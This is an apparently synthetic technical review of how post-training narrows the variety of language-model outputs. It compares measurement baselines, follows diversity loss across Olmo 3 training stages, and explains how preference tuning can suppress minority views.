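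The correction changes what a remedy has to do, because if the rare images already appear in response to an ordinary request, a differently worded prompt may bring them out. But Schaeffer and colleagues pooled responses from 15 models, and most of the rare images came from five that tended to answer with a list. Of the 37 images, 26 never appeared in a response that gave a single metaphor. A user of one of the other ten models might rarely see any of them.

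Time was also an unusually favourable example. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11 other topics, including love, travel and the internet, and the average similarity among each model's responses was highest for time.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer and colleagues' more general objection is to using responses to unrelated requests as the baseline for similarity. Two responses to the same request are usually in the same language, on the same topic and of about the same length, which raises their similarity even if their ideas have nothing in common. This makes a baseline drawn from unrelated responses, such as a description of a new religion and an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere, very easy to exceed.

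A stricter proposed baseline uses pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses express the same idea.

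Part of the original effect remained. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8 under min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The ratio is approximate because they describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but the chart it comes from appears to show averages for each request.

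The stricter baseline could also be too strict. It consists entirely of models' responses, so if all models write in the same style, that style raises the baseline and the comparison doesn't show it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that shared style added almost nothing to the similarity of responses on different topics. Without responses written by people, they could not rule out a larger effect among responses on the same topic.

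Another of the original measurements has the same problem. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses from the pool of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models on average. They treated this as a sign of convergence, because 25 completely distinct models would give a figure of one. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that indistinguishable models would give about 22. Neither paper measured the figure for writers who answer independently, so it is unclear whether eight is high or low by comparison.

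The two papers also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues found that responses stayed similar under min-p and concluded that preserving variety needs more general solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods that need no retraining. In their own test, rewording the prompt raised the embedding-based scores but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. It is still unknown how much of the similarity between responses is unusual, and embeddings of models' responses alone are not enough to determine this.

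### Comparing models with people

Anyone measuring variety should choose a baseline before looking at the scores. Testing whether a model is less varied than the people whose writing it might replace requires a baseline of people's responses to the same request. People asked for a metaphor for time, for example, might choose the river nearly as often as models do, since it is one of the oldest.

Such data have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but discarded the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

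In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one item from each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and repeated each request eight times. One-word answers either match or don't, so comparing them requires no embeddings or similarity threshold. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates surveyed around 2004, before chatbots existed. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of those categories. Their most common answer made up 69% of their responses on average, compared with 36% for people.

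| Category and answer | Share of people | Share of models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| tree: oak | 31% | 95% |
| fruit: orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| vegetable: tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| occupation: doctor | 33% | 32% |
| country: United States | 66% | 0.2% |

Models almost never gave some answers that people commonly gave, such as "orange". In the last row, the models' answers varied more than the students'. Most of the students named their own country, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. Greater variety can therefore make a model less representative, and a collision ratio of 1 would not show that a model gives the same answers as people.

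Each person answered once, but the pooled figures for models mix repeated answers from the same model with differences between models. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, using the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is strong evidence that models are more alike than people on such questions, though the comparison isn't exact because the students had listed as many items as they could and Parikh used only the first. People from more countries and age groups would probably have varied even more.

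There is similar evidence from tasks more creative than naming a tree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models and people took the same standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's, even after the researchers controlled for how the answers were structured.

The measured loss of variety can depend on which people the models are compared with. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models to answer questions about emotions as people from different countries would. When playing people from Mexico or Chile, two model families gave answers about friendly feelings that were at least as varied as people's. Across all the emotions, the models' answers were less varied than people's, and the gap was largest for Americans.

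The baseline should also match the intended use. If thousands of people will ask a service for a slogan, its slogans should be compared with those of many different writers. If one person wants ten ideas, it is fairer to compare them with ten ideas from one human adviser, who also tends to repeat favourite themes.

### Comparing a tuned model with its base model

Developers can measure the effect of tuning by comparing the tuned model with its base model on the same prompt. Comparing the tuned model only with people doesn't show whether tuning caused the gap, because the base model may already have favoured the same answers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), base and tuned models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories were much less varied in meaning, and those from the larger tuned models were generally the least varied.

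The sampling settings have to match too. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Using one temperature isolates the effect of training, but it understates how varied the base model is at its recommended setting. With commercial models, researchers may be unable to control the temperature. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before.

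Some of a base model's variety can also come from bad responses. In Karouzos and colleagues' story experiment, a judge model chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Developers can correct for this by measuring variety only among responses that pass a quality check. Karouzos and colleagues did so for tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only responses that passed, 38% of the decline in semantic diversity remained on short programming problems, and 83% remained on instructions with strict formatting rules.

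*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reaches a more favourable conclusion about tuning. It measures how much variety a user gets from responses that are good enough to use, and finds that preference-tuned models provide more of it than base models. This is because tuned models produce more good responses, even though those responses are no more varied than the base models' good ones.

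Suppose a base model gives 16 responses, of which four are usable and all four differ. A tuned model gives 16 usable responses containing six different ideas. The tuned model offers more usable ideas but repeats itself far more often. The number of usable ideas matters most to someone who will read all 16 responses. Someone with a good automatic filter could instead draw hundreds of responses from the base model and might find many more ideas.

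### Inspecting the tail

Averages and effective numbers mostly describe the common responses, so developers also have to look at the rare ones. This takes more samples than most studies use. An idea with a 1% probability in each response has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 responses and a 39% chance in 50. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 responses.

The number of distinct ideas also keeps rising as the sample grows, so comparing a count from 50 responses with a count from 500 is misleading. A fair comparison repeatedly draws 50 responses from the larger sample and averages the counts.

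A useful report therefore lists the ideas in order of frequency, for both the tuned model and the baseline, alongside the effective number. In Parikh's data, such a list shows that "orange" has almost disappeared. Someone still has to read the rare responses, because they can be good ideas, mistakes or a mix of both. Each model should also have its own list, since a few unusual models can supply most of the rare responses in a pooled sample.

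### Story patterns that general measures miss

Even a measure of meaning can miss the kind of variety that matters. A hundred stories with different characters, settings and vocabularies might be far apart in an embedding space, yet all begin with a description of the weather and move from grief to hope. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticises earlier work on variety in fiction for using general measures of wording and distance without specifying which features of a story are worth preserving.

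*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined two such features, the emotional arc (how a story's mood changes from beginning to end) and the type of opening. Both became less varied during training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity. Developers usually test these methods with measures of wording or embedding distance, so a method can appear to work while the stories become more alike in structure. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward, much as it can amplify a slight preference for familiar text.

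To measure these patterns, developers need a list of possible arcs or openings and a label for each story. They can then calculate the effective number of arcs from each arc's share of the stories, as they would for one-word answers. If 90 stories out of 100 have the same arc and the other ten each have a different one, the effective number from collisions is about 1.2, however much the stories' settings vary. Developers can only label a pattern they have already noticed, so it makes sense to begin by reading 20 or 30 responses to the same prompt side by side.

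## Finding the training stage that narrows a model's outputs

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows how much variety tuning removed, but not whether the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or later reinforcement learning. Developers need to know which stage caused the loss to decide what to change. An early and influential explanation attributed a model's behaviour to RLHF, although the model had not been trained with it.

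### The text-davinci episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there is no one answer, and many tokens in the reply had a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci, an older untuned model, chose fairly evenly. The post's original title attributed this lack of variety to RLHF.

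The author then added a correction after learning that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated responses, which is a form of SFT, and had not used RLHF. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF, and Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the model did not share the preference for 97. On four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the two tuned models.

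This made SFT a more likely cause of the narrowing but did not settle the matter. The highly rated responses may have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case SFT only reproduced narrowing that RLHF had caused. Conjecture also measured variety only in the next token. A commenter objected that a model can word each sentence of a story in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003 much worse than text-davinci-002 at writing varied poems. Outsiders could not resolve the disagreement because they had neither OpenAI's training data nor the checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from between the training stages.

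### Comparing SFT with RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training their own models. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 comparisons. They also tested best-of-16, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

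The researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT alone, although they contradicted each other about as often. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but only slightly. Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone cannot explain that effect. RLHF reduced variety most among summaries of the same post, but the published comparison does not include best-of-16 on that measure.

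Kirk and colleagues expected a stronger KL penalty to keep the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model, but quality and variety both fell. The formula for the optimum implies that variety should rise with a stronger penalty, which suggests that these runs did not reach the optimum. The study compared RLHF only with SFT, so it does not show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

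*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured a series of models after each training stage. SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole responses. A stage can therefore look harmless by one measure and damaging by the other, as in the dispute over text-davinci-003.

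For reasoning problems, the evidence suggested that SFT narrows a model's outputs. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tracked pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. During SFT, pass@1 improved while pass@k for larger k fell quickly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. Other researchers attributed the loss of variety in stories to DPO. These studies used different models, tasks and data, so their disagreement could be due to the data as much as the training method.

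### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two with Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They compared the base model with 12 descendants on 15 tasks. For most tasks, they drew 16 responses to each of up to 500 prompts.

The descendants belong to three lines. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its SFT data come from a wider range of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six models in the RL-Zero line go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

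The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. Semantic diversity is the average distance between embeddings of the final answers, excluding the written reasoning.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
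| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so the 38% loss of variety relative to the base model doesn't measure the effect of SFT on broad data alone. The next table shows the Instruct line in training order.

| Stage | Variety before | Variety after | Change relative to the stage's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning examples | 100% | 38% | −62% |
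| SFT on broader data | 38% | 62% | +63% |
| DPO | 62% | 39% | −37% |
| reinforcement learning | 39% | 34% | −13% |

The second round of SFT restored a good part of the variety that the first had removed, and DPO then removed most of that gain. SFT can therefore narrow or widen a model's outputs, depending on the data and the starting point. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses it to restore variety.

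DPO removed little variety from the Think line, partly because little was left, but it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% compared with 37% in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model is already narrow, its chosen and rejected responses are both close to its usual answer, so DPO has less to push apart. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two lines also used different preference pairs.

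Averages over 15 tasks hide large differences. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced variety on some tasks and increased it on school mathematics, where reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added:

| Task | Think: SFT, DPO, RL | Think retained | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL | Instruct retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stories | −56, −6, −1 | 37% | −49, −9, −4 | 37% |
| contested topics | −75, −3, +1 | 22% | −65, −11, −1 | 22% |
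| common misconceptions | −66, −13, 0 | 21% | −8, −48, −12 | 33% |
| school mathematics | −64, −6, 0 | 30% | −39, +21, −37 | 45% |
| one-sentence news summaries | −80, −6, +6 | 20% | −37, −44, 0 | 18% |
| predicting a program's output | −60, −8, +6 | 38% | −9, −63, −3 | 26% |

No training stage was the main cause of the narrowing on every task. On news summaries, almost all of the lost variety came from the two stages before reinforcement learning, but a developer who tested only school mathematics would blame reinforcement learning.

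### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but many of them had learned little. On school mathematics, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time. The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, while the final Instruct model scored 80% and the final Think model 93%. A judge model chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's about half the time, as it would if nothing had changed.

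One RL-Zero model, which was trained longer on code, is a better test. It solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt, while the other five solved fewer than 3%. Its correct programs were nearly as varied in structure as the base model's, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.59. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a skill with little loss of variety, though the base model solved so few problems that its score is based on limited data.

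*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a less favourable result for models of three sizes trained with reinforcement learning alone. It measured variety as the number of different correct solutions that eight attempts produced beyond the first. This number fell by 98–99% for the smallest model and by 42–72% for the larger ones, in some cases while the chance of solving the problem at all went up. The 93% figure therefore applies to Olmo 3 and one measure of variety, not to reinforcement learning in general.

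### Wrong answers removed or right answers narrowed

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 responses and then among only the correct ones, where there were at least two. If tuning removed only wrong answers, diversity among the correct responses would not change.

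On school mathematics, diversity among all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct responses it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061. About 65% of the loss therefore remained after wrong answers were excluded. The table shows this percentage for each task, next to the one stated in the paper's text.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of loss remaining | Share stated |
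|---|---|---|---|---|
| school mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |
| short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| strict formatting rules | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |

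The stated shares may average over several models, which would explain small differences. For MBPP, the gap between the stated 38% and the final Think model's 65% is probably too large for averaging to explain. The 38% matches the share of the loss that disappears, so the paper may have swapped the two. Either way, removing mistakes explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval and very little of it on formatting rules.

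The base model's second figure covers only problems that it solved at least twice in 16 attempts, which are mostly the easier ones, while the tuned model's also covers harder problems. Comparing the two models on the same problems would be fairer.

Narrowing among correct answers matters to anyone who draws several responses and takes the most common answer. On school mathematics, taking the most common answer raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93% to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for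 the Think model.

### Switching off written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because writing out their reasoning leads them to the same conclusion each time. They report that making the models skip the reasoning and answer at once restored no diversity on any task. They conclude that the loss lies in the models' weights, not in the format of their responses.

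Their detailed results support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where variety changed little or fell, but variety rose considerably on the three summarisation tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, semantic diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. However, the share of cases where the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries.

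Accuracy also fell on six other tasks, including school mathematics (by 18 percentage points) and geometry (by 32), but it rose from 16% to 28% on predicting a program's output. Turning off reasoning is therefore a poor way to recover useful variety, though the claim that it recovers none is too strong.

### Stories and contested topics

Stories started with the most variety. In both the Think and Instruct lines, their semantic diversity fell by about 63%, and the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

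The judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Most of that preference was in place by the end of SFT, when the judge already chose the Think model's stories 96.8% of the time and the Instruct model's 93.1%. DPO and reinforcement learning together added 0.5 percentage points for Think and 4.2 for Instruct, and removed a further 8% and 14% of the base model's variety, respectively. The win rate may understate what these later stages achieved, especially for Think, because a model that already beats the base model 97% of the time can improve a great deal without its win rate changing. Comparing the final model's stories directly with the SFT model's would show how much they improved. The judge also saw only one pair of stories at a time, so it could not penalise a model for telling the same story repeatedly.

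On contested topics, both lines kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity. The final Instruct model's responses agreed with each other slightly more often than they contradicted each other, while the Think model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures can detect a narrower range of answers but not which opinions are missing.

### How far the results extend

All 13 checkpoints come from one model family with 7 billion parameters. Larger models could lose more variety, since in an earlier comparison the larger tuned models generally wrote the least varied stories. The Think and Instruct lines differ in the number of source models, the kinds of task, whether the data includes written reasoning, and the starting checkpoint, so the study cannot show which of these mattered. DPO always followed SFT, so it is unknown how much variety it would remove if applied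 directly to the base model.

The advice to train without a KL penalty also has weak support. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small recovery in variety during reinforcement learning to the lack of a penalty, but the Instruct line had no penalty either and lost variety at the same stage. They did not test that stage with a penalty.

The low sampling temperature explains little of the loss. The base model's semantic diversity was only about 14% higher on average at its recommended settings. The researchers did not repeat this check on the tuned models, which might gain more or less from a higher temperature.

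Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled the older Olmo 2 at a temperature of 1.0. To measure variety, they gave a base model several responses to the same prompt and calculated how hard the last one was to predict from the others, lowering the score for incoherent text. Variety fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. The responses stopped at 100 tokens, so the measure would miss stories that begin differently but end alike.

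There is less evidence from other model families. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined Zephyr, built on Mistral 7B, and Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B. In both, the probabilities for the first token of a response became more concentrated at each training stage. As the text-davinci dispute showed, more concentrated token probabilities don't necessarily mean that responses are more alike in meaning.

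A controlled experiment suggests that SFT, DPO and RLHF can each narrow a model's outputs if the training data are one-sided. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. All three methods made that side dominate the models' ordinary answers and made the models worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to. With DPO and RLHF, the models lost more of this ability when the KL penalty was weaker. Real training data are chosen for many aims, so the effect in a commercial model may be much smaller.

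### Auditing one's own checkpoints

A developer can use the same approach on a model in training, with some changes to avoid the problems above.

1. Save the base model and the checkpoint after every stage, and record which checkpoint each stage started from. Without that record, Instruct's second round of SFT would look like a loss.

2. Choose a few hundred prompts that resemble the intended use before looking at any scores. Include open requests, contested topics and problems with checkable answers, and report each group separately.

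3. Draw at least 16 responses to each prompt from every checkpoint at the same temperature. Then repeat the test at the settings that users will get. Much larger samples are necessary to see what has happened to rare responses.

4. Calculate each stage's effect both as a share of the base model's variety and as a share of what the stage started with. Redraw the prompts at random, with replacement, about 1,000 times and recalculate. If a change of 4% often switches sign, it is too small to act on. This does not capture differences between training runs, which only a second run can reveal.

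5. Measure quality alongside variety, and compare each checkpoint directly with the one before it. For checkable tasks, repeat the calculation on correct responses, using only problems that both checkpoints solved at least twice.

6. Check pass@k before choosing an SFT checkpoint for reinforcement learning. In a case study of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that longer SFT raised pass@1, but lowered the best pass@10 after reinforcement learning from 0.81 to 0.48. The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was a worse starting point than those with less SFT. Even pass@k is not sufficient, because checkpoints with the same score can differ greatly in how evenly they spread their probability.

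7. Ask explicitly for views and styles that have become rare. A model that usually gives one view but can still argue another on request has lost less than a model that can do neither. Dierking and colleagues found that ordinary prompts do not distinguish the two.

8. Change one thing at a time to find the cause. For example, fine-tune the base model separately on narrow and broad data, then apply DPO to both with the same preference pairs. If DPO removes a similar share of variety from each, the pairs or the method are the likelier cause. If it removes far more from one, the earlier SFT matters too. Short runs on part of the data make this cheaper, but they can miss losses that appear late in training.

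9. Run the tests for rare harmful responses on the same checkpoints. If DPO removes a fifth of the variety along with most of the remaining harmful responses, changing its data is a better first step than dropping it. If harmful responses were already as rare after SFT, there is a stronger case for a shorter or gentler DPO stage.

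## What minority views and less common knowledge lose

On contested topics, Olmo 3's tuned models kept only 22% of the base model's variety of meaning, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which opinions had been lost. The formula for preference tuning's optimum suggests that they were the views most raters reject. Tuning can make such a view almost disappear even when a fifth of the raters hold it.

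### How an 80/20 split becomes a million to one

Suppose two responses take opposite sides of a political question, and a share p of raters prefers response y. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raters' odds, p/(1 − p), equal the exponential of the reward gap. A reward model that fits these choices exactly can therefore give y a reward of ln p and the other response a reward of ln(1 − p). Because exp(ln p/β) is p^(1/β), the optimum becomes

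π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for RLHF and DPO and apply it to raters who split 80/20. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1, and the minority's response gets about 0.0001% of the probability. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split leaves the minority's response with 1.8%.

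More options make little difference. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Raising these shares to the tenth power and rescaling them to total 100% gives the minimum wage 99.996%. The other three answers, which 45% of respondents chose, get about 0.004% combined.

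The calculation describes only the optimum, and it assumes that raters compared responses with different viewpoints. If both responses in every pair take the same side, the raters' opinions have no direct effect on which side the model takes.

### When the reference model is already one-sided

Minority views can also lose out at β = 1, where tuning counts the raters' preference only once. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this can happen even with a perfect reward model, because the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference model strongly favours one response, the tuned model can give the other almost no probability, even though some people prefer it. They call the extreme case preference collapse.

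The next table combines both effects for raters who split 80/20. It shows how often the tuned model would give the minority's response.

| Minority response's share in the reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 1 in 104 million |
| 10% | 2.7% | 1 in 9.4 million |
| 50% | 20% | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 90% | 69% | 1 in 117,000 |
| 99% | 96% | 1 in 10,600 |

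At β = 1, the reference model largely determines the outcome and can even put the minority's response ahead, but at β = 0.1 the majority wins in every row. A one-sided reference model therefore matters most when a large β keeps tuning gentle. At the settings Slocum and colleagues call usual, the small β is the bigger problem.

Xiao and colleagues tested how one-sided reference models are by drawing two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that differences in length may explain this imbalance, since longer responses are usually less probable. The result is weak evidence about opinions, because the same view can be worded in a vast number of ways. Two particular responses can therefore differ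 a million-fold in probability even if the views they express are equally common.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y), so training maximises the average of R(y) − ln π(y). The optimal π(y) is then proportional to exp(R(y)) and doesn't depend on a reference model or β. For rewards of ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, the model gives the two responses 80% and 20% of the time, exactly matching the raters.

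On its own, this bonus made OPT-1.3B write nonsense. The model's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. For one sensible response to be as likely as all the meaningless ones combined, its reward would have to be about 108 higher than theirs. After tuning, the model's perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF, so each token was roughly as hard to predict as a random pick from 2,344 options.

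Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. On pairs of responses, the mismatch between the tuned model's odds and the reward model's odds (zero is a perfect match) fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so more than half remained. Views that were already very rare in the reference model fall below the threshold and get no bonus. And if the reward model's odds don't reflect how the raters were split, matching them reproduces the error.

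### How reward learning counts votes

A reward model trained on many people's choices must combine them into one score per response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. If raters compare every pair equally often, a response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

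With two responses, this is a majority vote. With three, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Response A beats each rival head to head, but B gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this as a known failing of Borda count, though a developer might reasonably prefer a response that nobody ranks last. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the raters' choices gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, B becomes about 21 times as likely as A. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have been about 58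 times as likely as B. Adding an unpopular third response can therefore reverse which view the model favours.

Votes also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and that mentioning the grants takes one point of benefit from each of them but gives each low-income user ten. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points per user. Yet a response that mentions the grants loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't, and at β = 0.1 the chatbot would almost never give it.

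Fitting the reward model better cannot fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a mild preference and a strong one can produce the same choice. They also point out that giving strong preferences more weight could be dangerous, since it would favour whoever has the most extreme ones.

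Developers can detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. One of the new models did so 32.1% of the time when responses were compared by their average scores, but only 13.4% of the time when they were compared by the low end of their ranges. Its accuracy on helpfulness did not change.

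Judging a response by the low end of its range of scores is a useful safeguard against harmful responses, but it disadvantages minorities because it penalises anything that people disagree about. The Pell Grant response, which most users mildly dislike and some badly need, would also have a wide range of scores, so this method would penalise it.

### One reward model for two groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how often a single reward model predicted the choices of each of two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following written descriptions of what each group liked. The researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority raters in the training data.

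| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs as the ratio of majority to minority rises from 1:1 to 2:1, so a group does not have to be small to lose its influence. At 10:1, the reward model is wrong about the minority's preferences more than half the time, and training the language model against it moves the language model away from what the minority wants.

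The proposed alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts raters into groups without using group labels. It starts with two reward models, assigns each rater to the one that better predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats. In the experiments, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. The language model then trains at each step on the reward model of whichever group currently gives its responses the lowest score.

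Chakraborty and colleagues compared the resulting models with an untuned starting model, Tulu2-7B, on three pairs of groups. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each tuned model won, judged by each group's preferences.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 data: majority, minority | MaxMin: same groups |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1, 45.1 | 57.5, 60.0 |
| P2 | 54.0, 46.0 | 54.5, 56.0 |
| P3 | 56.0, 45.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |

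The minority gained 10 to 15 percentage points in each pair, and the majority lost nothing. With only 50 test prompts, any one of these gains could be partly luck, but all three were in the same direction. Simulated raters who follow a short description are also easier to sort than real people, whose tastes overlap.

MaxMin works best when one response can satisfy both groups. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin produced short, positive ones. When the groups want opposite things, no response can satisfy both. If each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, MaxMin would give each answer half the time, ignoring the KL penalty, whether the minority is 20% of raters or 1%. The same rule would give a small group that likes dangerous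 instructions as much influence as everyone else, so developers still have to decide which preferences to protect.

### When amplifying the majority helps

An 80/20 split can also occur when everyone prefers the same response but 20% of the recorded choices are mistakes. The correct result is then close to 100/0, which a small β produces. Slocum and colleagues accept this possibility, noting that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used and that other researchers attribute much of this to noise. In their tests on mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions, and methods that preserve more variety helped only on hard questions when the model had many attempts.

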